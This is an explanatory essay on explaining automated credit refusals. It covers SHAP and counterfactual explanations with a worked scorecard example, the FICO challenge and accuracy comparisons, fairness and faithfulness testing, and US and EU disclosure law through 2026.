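SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) estimates Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. The method starts from a comparison case and adds the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the model's output. The size of that change can depend on the order in which features are added, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders.

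The comparison is the same person with no missed payment and no high ratio, who would score 50 + 10 = 60 and get the loan. The bank can use SHAP to explain either the fall in the score from 60 to 28 or the change in the decision from 1 to 0.

| Order | Change in score from the ratio | Change in score from the missed payment | Change in decision from the ratio | Change in decision from the missed payment |
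|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio added first | −20 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Missed payment added first | −20 | −12 | −1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −20 | −12 | −½ | −½ |

The scorecard subtracts the same points for each problem, whichever is added first. The bank would approve a person with either problem alone, so it refuses only when the second is added. Each problem comes second in one of the two orders, so each is assigned half the effect on the decision.

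Both explanations are correct. An applicant given the first would conclude that debt mattered more than the missed payment, and an applicant given the second would conclude that they mattered equally. Neither applicant is told outright that fixing one problem is enough. The first applicant can work this out if they also know the score and the cut-off, because 28 + 12 = 40. The second applicant, seeing two equal halves, might think that fixing one problem would get them only halfway to a loan. A counterfactual explanation, such as "without the missed payment, we would have approved you", avoids this misunderstanding.

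The points attributed to each factor also depend on the choice of comparison. Compared with someone who has the same missed payment but a low ratio, and so scores 48, the applicant loses 20 points for debt and none for the missed payment. In practice, SHAP usually averages over many past cases, which makes the comparison less arbitrary but harder to describe to an applicant.

Shapley values do have useful guarantees. One is local accuracy, which means that the contributions add up to the difference being explained (here, 20 + 12 = 32). The calculation is exact for two features, but the number of feature combinations grows quickly. With 23 features there are about 8.4 million, so SHAP often has to estimate the values. *TRACE* notes that a version called TreeSHAP can calculate them exactly and efficiently for models built from trees.

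*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that misleading SHAP scores come from the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, and proposes a replacement based on logic. One logical test identifies facts that would guarantee a refusal whatever else was in the file. A ratio of 46% and one missed payment together guarantee a refusal, since the best possible total with both is 28, but neither does so alone. Dividing this result among the features gives each of the two problems half. This correction may prevent other errors, but it wouldn't show this applicant that fixing one problem is enough.

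### The FICO challenge

The best-known test of Rudin's accuracy claim on loan data began in 2018. FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features, and asked researchers to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. About half did, so these were unusually risky borrowers. FICO also wanted explanations of the whole model and of individual predictions.

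Rudin's group entered a two-layer additive model. It sorts the 23 features into ten families, such as missed payments and length of credit history, and calculates a separate risk of default for each family:

family risk = σ(starting value + points for the family's features)

overall risk = σ(starting value + α₁ × family risk 1 + … + α₁₀ × family risk 10)

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. No α can be negative, so a higher risk in one family never lowers the overall risk. In one demonstration case, a reader can see that missed payments contributed most to the overall risk of 95.2%, followed by the age of the accounts.

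The researchers also replaced each numerical feature with a set of yes-or-no questions about its range, a step called binning. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, they compared their model with its rivals, with and without this step:

| Model | Accuracy, binned features | AUC, binned features | AUC, original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 0.806 | |
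| Single-layer additive model | 0.736 | 0.805 | |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost (many small trees added together) | 0.732 | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.731 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.697 | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The two-layer model's lead over XGBoost and the neural network was tiny, while binning raised the network's AUC by 0.050 and logistic regression's by 0.030. Data preparation mattered much more than the choice among these models. A bank that compared XGBoost with a logistic regression trained on carelessly prepared data could easily blame the gap in AUC on the simpler model's simplicity, when better preparation would close it.

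One of the 23 features, the "external risk estimate", combines several markers of risk into one number. A person can see how many points the model gives for that number without knowing how it was calculated, so some of the complexity may lie outside the interpretable model.

IBM's winning entry, the model of two short rules, was about two percentage points less accurate than the best model of any kind, according to Arya and colleagues. On 1,000 applications, that would mean about 20 more mistakes. Rudin's group tested rules of this type and measured an accuracy of 0.711 but an AUC of only 0.621. Rules that divide applicants into two groups are poorly suited to ranking them, and a bank needs a ranking to charge riskier borrowers more or move its cut-off.

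FICO tested how well data scientists could predict the models' outputs from the explanations. IBM came first, and Rudin's group received a separate recognition award. FICO didn't disclose the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much easier IBM's rules were to use. The test also didn't measure whether the explanations were faithful to how the models worked.

### Newer evidence on accuracy

The FICO results are several years old and come from one dataset, and a more recent comparison found a larger gap. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792. Given 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the network would rank about 58 more pairs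 correctly than logistic regression. A lender would have good reason to want that improvement, and so would reliable borrowers whom the simpler model ranks too low. FinRegLab's simulations also favoured machine-learning models over older ones.

This is evidence that simpler models can predict less well, but it doesn't show that every interpretable model would have done worse. Alcarva's interpretable benchmark was a logistic regression. On the FICO data, binning alone closed most of the gap between logistic regression on the original features and the best model. An additive model with curves might also have come closer to the neural network on the newer data.

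The choice of interpretable model matters, as Billa and colleagues found in a 2026 comparison across 79 classification datasets. The task in each, as in lending, was to predict which of two groups a case belongs to. Explainable Boosting Machines, a type of additive model, had a slight advantage, and Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, usually did badly, but the rest had no stable ranking. The researchers could rarely predict which method would do best from properties such as the number of cases, the number of features and how much the groups overlapped. One disappointing scorecard is therefore weak evidence against interpretable models as a class. The study compared interpretable models only with each other, so it can't show what a bank would lose by avoiding black boxes.

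### Why the gap varies

Complex models gain most when they can find patterns that a simple model cannot represent. Suppose the default rate is 5% for borrowers with neither a high ratio nor a missed payment, 10% for those with either problem alone, and 50% for those with both. A basic logistic regression multiplies the odds of default by a fixed factor for each problem. If it exactly matched the rates for borrowers with neither problem or just one, it would predict only 19% for those with both. A neural network could learn the 50% rate from enough examples.

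A developer who noticed this pattern could add a line to the scorecard that subtracts more points when both problems are present. The simple model would then predict as well as the network. Rudin argues more generally that an interpretable model may also be able to use the "hidden patterns" that a black box exploits. However, a scorecard with dozens of such lines would be hard to follow.

The gap also depends on how much work people have already done to make the features meaningful. Chen and colleagues expected similar results from most methods on the FICO data because each feature already had a clear meaning. By contrast, a single pixel carries almost no information about what a photograph shows, and deep networks greatly outperform older methods on photographs because they build useful features themselves. A bank that feeds a model raw records of every card purchase is closer to the photograph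 case than one that uses a credit bureau's summaries.

Comparisons on a fixed dataset can also understate the value of a model that people can read. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. The methods differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. But interpreting the results exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. This was one project, and developers can also use explanations to debug a black box, but it suggests that a lender should compare models after its staff have had time to improve the data.

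A complex model can help build a simple one. Arya and colleagues describe a semiconductor manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree. IBM used information from an accurate neural network to train the tree and improved its performance by about 13%. The engineers then tightened their control of the factors in the tree, and the share of wafers that met specifications rose by 1.3%. The tree gave them some of the network's accuracy without relying on an explanation of the network.

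### A simple model can still be unfair

Alcarva's interpretable model already disadvantaged one ethnic and socioeconomic group, although the developers had excluded sensitive attributes. The model's disparate-impact ratio, which divides the group's approval rate by everyone else's, was 0.67. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of this group. Among people who would repay, the group's approval rate was also 16.5 percentage points lower.

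The neural network was worse, with a ratio of 0.58. But Alcarva also tested ways of reducing the disparity, including adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model can't easily guess an applicant's group from its predictions. This method raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, making the model both fairer by this measure and more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression.

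Rudin argues that people can detect and debate unfairness more easily in an interpretable model. That may be true, but a lender could examine every weight in the logistic regression and still not see the ratio of 0.67, which comes from comparing approval rates across groups.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

A bank that chooses a black box needs to know whether its explanations are faithful. According to *Feature salience* (2026), researchers often test this by removing or scrambling the features that an explanation ranks highest. If the model's performance drops sharply, they conclude that the model uses those features.

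But a feature can matter to the model even if it contains no information about who will default. Suppose holiday spending raises everyone's debt-to-income ratio by four percentage points in December. December applicants are no more likely to default than anyone else, but a model that uses the month can correct an applicant's ratio from 46% to 42%. Removing the month would make the model less accurate, so an explanation that ranked it highly would do well on the test. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

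The explanation would be faithful to the model, but an applicant might wrongly conclude that the bank thinks December borrowers are safer. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that popular explanation methods can't reliably answer important questions about a model, its training data or a particular input, and that researchers should define a correct explanation before they design a method to produce one. An interpretable scorecard with a line reading "applied in December: add 5" could lead to the same mistake, but it would at least show the officer exactly how the model used the month.

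Asking experts whether explanations look sensible is a poor substitute for testing faithfulness. Arya and colleagues report that when a company's complaint classifier made mistakes, experts found about 80% of one method's explanations reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach similar to LIME. This helped the company's staff trust the system, but it doesn't show that the classifier used those reasons, because a false reason can be just as plausible as a true one.

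Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews studies in which explanations made people rely on AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced this overreliance. Showing people a simple model's workings has had mixed results too, so a bank can't assume that either approach will improve its officers' judgement.

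### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods can't establish that a particular decision was mistaken. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. A bank may refuse someone who would have repaid, or it may refuse someone whose features, judged correctly, meet its own standard of risk. An applicant who could prove either mistake would have a strong case for reversing the decision.

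People usually become suspicious of an explanation when it conflicts with what they know about lending. For example, a model might subtract 36 points for three missed payments but only 30 for four. LIME might then show an applicant with three missed payments that one more would raise their score. The applicant would be right to suspect an error, but it probably lies in the deduction for four missed payments, and the refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when an applicant's intuition is correct, an explanation can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case without showing that the decision on that applicant was wrong. Their proof covers LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that looks for facts that nearly always lead to the same decision.

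They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The applicant might show that the file contains a false fact, as when a credit record wrongly lists a missed payment. To learn whether the mistake changed the decision, the applicant would need to see the file and try the corrected figures in the model. The applicant might also have relevant evidence that the model ignored, such as the inheritance.

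Disagreement among equally good models could provide further grounds. Suppose the bank uses the same procedure to train 20 models of about equal accuracy, and 14 refuse the applicant while six approve. Whichever decision is right, at least six models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. Even a completely faithful explanation of the one model the bank chose would not show this uncertainty.

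These arguments also apply to simple models. The sum 50 − 20 − 12 + 10 doesn't show that the missed payment was recorded in error, that the applicant has savings, or that another scorecard would have approved the loan. But an applicant who has the scorecard can recalculate the result with corrected figures, whereas with a black box the bank has to run the model again.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, partly defend counterfactual explanations by arguing that an explanation doesn't have to prove a decision was wrong if it gives the bank enough reason to review it. For example, if a black box would have approved the applicant if their ethnicity had been different, the bank should review the decision, even if a smaller change to their debts would also have led to approval.

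It is hard to ensure that applicants receive the right counterfactual. Several can be true at once, so a bank that wants to avoid complaints could mention the debts and leave out ethnicity. The bank might also miss a combination. For example, changing both an applicant's ethnicity and sex might reverse the decision even if changing either alone would not. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of such features. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model. They accept that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. A refused applicant who already knew that the missed payment was recorded in error could still use such a service to test the file without it.

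### Making lenders justify the black box

Rudin doubts that companies will adopt simple models voluntarily, because they can charge for a secret model's predictions more easily than for rules that anyone can copy. On data from one Florida county, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses far more factors. Courts continued to use COMPAS. Its documentation suggests that it might even be interpretable if its owner published the model.

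Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, organisations should not use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would have excluded the neural network on the FICO data, but allowed it on Alcarva's data unless someone found a better interpretable model than the logistic regression. The result would depend on how hard the lender searched for such a model, and a lender that preferred the black box would have little reason to search hard.

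A weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A useful report from a lender would cover well-prepared additive models as well as a basic logistic regression, and would give approval rates by group as well as AUC. A regulator could then see whether giving up a readable model had gained the lender 58 extra correct rankings in 1,000 or none.

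## What the law says a refused applicant must be told

US and EU law each set a minimum for what a bank must explain to a refused applicant, but neither entitles the applicant to a copy of the scorecard. In the United States, the applicant is entitled to the main reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, someone refused by an automated system can demand an explanation of how it reached the result, in terms they can follow.

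### Specific reasons within 30 days

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. It also requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons in writing, in what lenders call an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, the bank has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The bank can include the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

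Under Regulation B, a lender may not give only a vague reason for refusing credit. It is insufficient to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected the relevant passages in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A letter containing only "you scored 28 and needed 40" would therefore be illegal, even though it would disclose a cut-off that banks usually keep secret. A letter would comply without giving any numbers if it named the debts and the missed payment.

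The reasons must also match the factors the lender scored. A bank can't tick the nearest box on a sample form if the real reason isn't listed there. Under the regulation's official commentary, for example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The law therefore requires less explanation than MYCIN gave in the 1970s, when a physician could type WHY to see the rule it was using.

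The commentary leaves lenders some choice over which reasons count as principal. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Another uses the average among all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods rank this applicant's problems differently:

| | Debt-to-income ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
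| This applicant's points | −20 | −12 |
| Average near the cut-off | −14 | −3 |
| Shortfall against that average | 6 | 9 |
| Average of all applicants | −8 | −5 |
| Shortfall against that average | 12 | 7 |

The missed payment comes first by one method and the ratio by the other, much as SHAP's results depend on the comparison case. The difference matters little here because the bank would list both. But according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so for a model with 40 features, the choice of method could determine whether a factor appears in the notice.

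The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender relies on a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because the reasons for a low score may not be the reasons the bank refused the loan.

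### The notice this applicant would receive

The bank in the example used a credit report but no bought-in score. Its notice might read:

> We cannot approve your application for a personal loan. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Your debts are too high in relation to your income.
> - Your credit report lists a missed payment in the last 24 months.
>
> We based this decision partly on a report from Northside Credit Bureau (address and telephone number below). The bureau did not make the decision and cannot tell you why we made it. If you ask within 60 days, the bureau must send you a free copy of your report. You can dispute any inaccurate information in it with the bureau.

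A standard paragraph about discrimination would follow, naming the federal agency that supervises the bank.

If the missed payment is a mistake, the applicant can use this notice to find and dispute it, and correcting it would be enough to get the loan approved.

But the applicant can't know that in advance. The notice omits the ratio of 46%, the 40% threshold, the points for each problem, the total and the cut-off. Someone who reads two reasons may assume that they have to fix both. The applicant also can't learn from the notice that their seven-year-old account earned 10 points, which they might lose by closing it. The bank doesn't have to reveal which past borrowers it used to set the points, or how often the scorecard wrongly refuses people like this applicant.

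### Black boxes and the withdrawn circulars

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that ECOA doesn't permit lenders to use models so complex that the lenders can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

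A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against relying on the sample forms. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The CFPB said that it now issues guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the cost of compliance, that it is cutting back enforcement, and that nobody has a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and left open whether it would reissue some of the documents.

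The legal duty to give reasons remains because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center's legal library, in its entry on the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), also points out that the CFPB doesn't dispute the content of any of the documents in that notice. A bank that sent no reasons because its neural network was too complicated would still be breaking the law. The CFPB would be less likely to act, but other regulators, the states and the applicant still could.

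ECOA therefore requires the lender to know why its model refused an applicant, but not to understand the whole model. A bank using the ten-level decision tree could comply, because an officer can read any one applicant's path. A bank using a neural network could perhaps comply too, if it could show that the reasons it extracted were accurate. That would be hard, given how unstable LIME's explanations can be.

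### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as a poor credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

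The company had told CK very little. It had disclosed that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received also showed that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019. The company supplied nothing new, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

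The Vienna court had already consulted an expert, who wanted CK to receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. For the refused loan, that would be the whole scorecard, filled in with the applicant's figures. The expert also wanted the company to give CK a list of the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company's account was true.

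The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and show her which of her data the company had used. The company had to provide it even if the calculation was complex.

The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that sent a refused applicant its model's seven billion weights would therefore break the law, even though it had disclosed everything about the model's calculations. Sending the invented scorecard might be enough, since the Court objected to complex formulas and this one is a four-line sum, but sending the scorecard with 4,000 features clearly would not be.

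The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the loan applicant, "We would have approved you without the missed payment, or with a debt-to-income ratio of 40% or less." This is more useful than the American notice because the applicant learns that either change alone would have been enough.

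It also means that the right to an explanation doesn't oblige a bank to use an interpretable model. The bank can produce an accurate what-if statement by rerunning the application through a black box. One could object that such a statement doesn't describe a procedure or any principles, since a scorecard, a tree and a network could all produce the same one. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether a what-if statement would be enough in CK's case.

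The words "actually applied" rule out some post-hoc explanations. An explanation that cites postcodes would not meet the requirement if the bank's network never used them, even if it matched every decision the network made. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why it gave CK a favourable result but gave the phone operator a different one.

An applicant who suspects a mistake in the file has a separate right to see the personal data itself. The Court also tied the explanation to CK's rights to give her point of view and contest the decision, because she could not use them effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

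These explanation rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank whose officers really weigh each file might argue that they don't apply to its refusals.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

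Dun & Bradstreet had in effect decided for itself what it could keep secret. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a national law can't fix the outcome in advance.

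The refused applicant might therefore learn that the missed payment was decisive without learning that it lowered their score by exactly 12 points. An official who had seen the points could check whether the bank's explanation was true, which the applicant can't do because they aren't allowed to see the model. The authority would need staff who can read the model, and a scorecard is much easier to read than a neural network.

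### Newer European rules for credit scoring

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive. Under it, when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a person to review it. This right applies even if a loan officer also took part in the decision.

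The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13, on transparency, requires the system's provider to give the bank, not the applicant, the information that staff need to interpret the output. Under Article 26, the bank must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person who suffers a significant adverse effect ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant it, so it may add little for people refused consumer loans.

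These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed Articles 13 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which kept the August 2026 date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems were also postponed, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027.

### American regulators in 2026

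Colorado rewrote its AI law in 2026, before the original version took effect, and the new one is due to start on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about loans. A company that refuses someone with the help of such a system must explain in plain language what was decided and what role the system played. The person can also ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

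Being able to correct data and get a review is probably more useful to the loan applicant than a description of the system's role. A bank could accurately describe that role as "our software scored your application and an officer confirmed the result", which contains no more about the missed payment than the federal notice does.

Federal bank regulators have concentrated on how banks manage their models. In 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced earlier guidance on model risk (OCC, 2026). As part of this change, the OCC rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance would therefore not cover a language model that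 a bank used to judge loan applications.

In November, the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued a framework specifically on AI for examiners to assess how banks use what it calls "super intelligence", including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the term comes from a recent executive order and covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence". The framework has sections on documentation, compliance, testing, and reporting and transparency.

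The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new duties for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC intends it as a resource for examiners and doesn't expect banks to measure themselves against it. The OCC also accepts that a bank may classify a system's risk by its consequences and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A scorecard and a neural network that decide the same loans could then fall into the same risk class, even though an officer can follow only the scorecard's calculations.

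Better Markets criticised the framework for ignoring the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, one of the group's directors, asked of lenders that can't explain a refusal, "How can a bank claim its processes are credible?" His colleague Phillip Basil added that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports both complaints and the group's call for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI.

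ECOA already guarantees reasons, and Better Markets itself called explainability a legal obligation in August, so its criticism is best read as a complaint about supervision. If examiners don't check whether a bank's stated reasons are accurate, few other people can, because applicants see only their own notices. The proposed guarantee would help applicants only if it required banks to disclose more than ECOA does, such as the effect each factor had.

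Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave two speeches on AI that month, *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026) and *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). The second was his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies and lead to unfair decisions.

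Adverse action notices are poorly suited to exposing such proxies. "Insufficient rental history" could be a specific and accurate reason even if the feature mainly disadvantaged one ethnic group. PYMNTS also notes that an applicant's rights depend on where the lender got the rental record. If the record came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, so the applicant knows where to dispute a mistake.

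### When a lawful explanation is hollow

Critics of these rules can point out that a lender may obey them and still leave an applicant understanding little about the refusal. The American notice names facts but not the rule that made them count. Even the European what-if statement lets the lender choose which change to mention, which is the problem Huang and Grote raised. An applicant also can't tell from either document whether the bank's threshold is reasonable.

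A bare reason can be enough to expose an error. A Senate report from the 1970s, quoted in the CFPB's circular, expressed the hope that applicants would be able "to rectify the mistake" when a lender had acted on misinformation. The applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment needs that chance. In the Financial Conduct Authority's trial, people spotted wrong data slightly more often with a short explanation than with a long list, so a fuller account might even distract the applicant.

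This defence works only if the applicant can recognise the error from the notice. Suppose the applicant pays $1,840 a month towards debts and earns $5,000, a ratio of 36.8%, but a clerk typed the income as $4,000. The scorecard then uses 46% and subtracts 20 points. The reason given in the notice is that the debts are "too high in relation to your income", and the applicant, who doesn't know that the threshold is 40%, concludes that the bank considers 36.8% too much. The free credit report won't help, because the mistake is in the bank's file.

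Printing "46%" in the notice would reveal the error at once without disclosing a trade secret, since the figure describes the applicant rather than the model. Regulation B doesn't require the bank to print it. Under the GDPR, the applicant could find the wrong income by requesting the data, but only if they thought to ask.

American courts have reasoned that lenders are also less likely to discriminate when they know they must explain a refusal. This deterrent is strongest when a loan officer would have to write down a prejudice, and weakest when a model has learned to use an innocent-looking proxy.

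### Matching the rules to the two properties

The classifications below concern what the applicant gains, except where the table names someone else.

| Rule | What it provides | Interpretability, transparency or neither | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal reasons for a refusal | Neither, because the lender can withhold the rule behind the reasons | In force |
| FCRA | The bureau's name, access to the credit report, and any credit score used | Neither, because it opens the file and not the lender's model | In force |
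| CFPB circulars of 2022 and 2023 | Guidance that complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons | Neither | Withdrawn on 12 May 2025 |
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied | Interpretability of one decision | In force for solely automated decisions |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and human review | Interpretability of one decision | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
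| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that lets the bank interpret the output | Both, but for the bank | Due on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that the bank uses a high-risk system | Transparency, limited to the system's use | Due on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Interpretability of one decision, in part | Dated 2 August 2026; practical effect before December 2027 doubtful |
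| Colorado's AI law | The system's role, correction of data and human review | Transparency, limited to the system's role | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| OCC framework | A resource for bank examiners | Neither | Issued in November 2026; not binding on banks |
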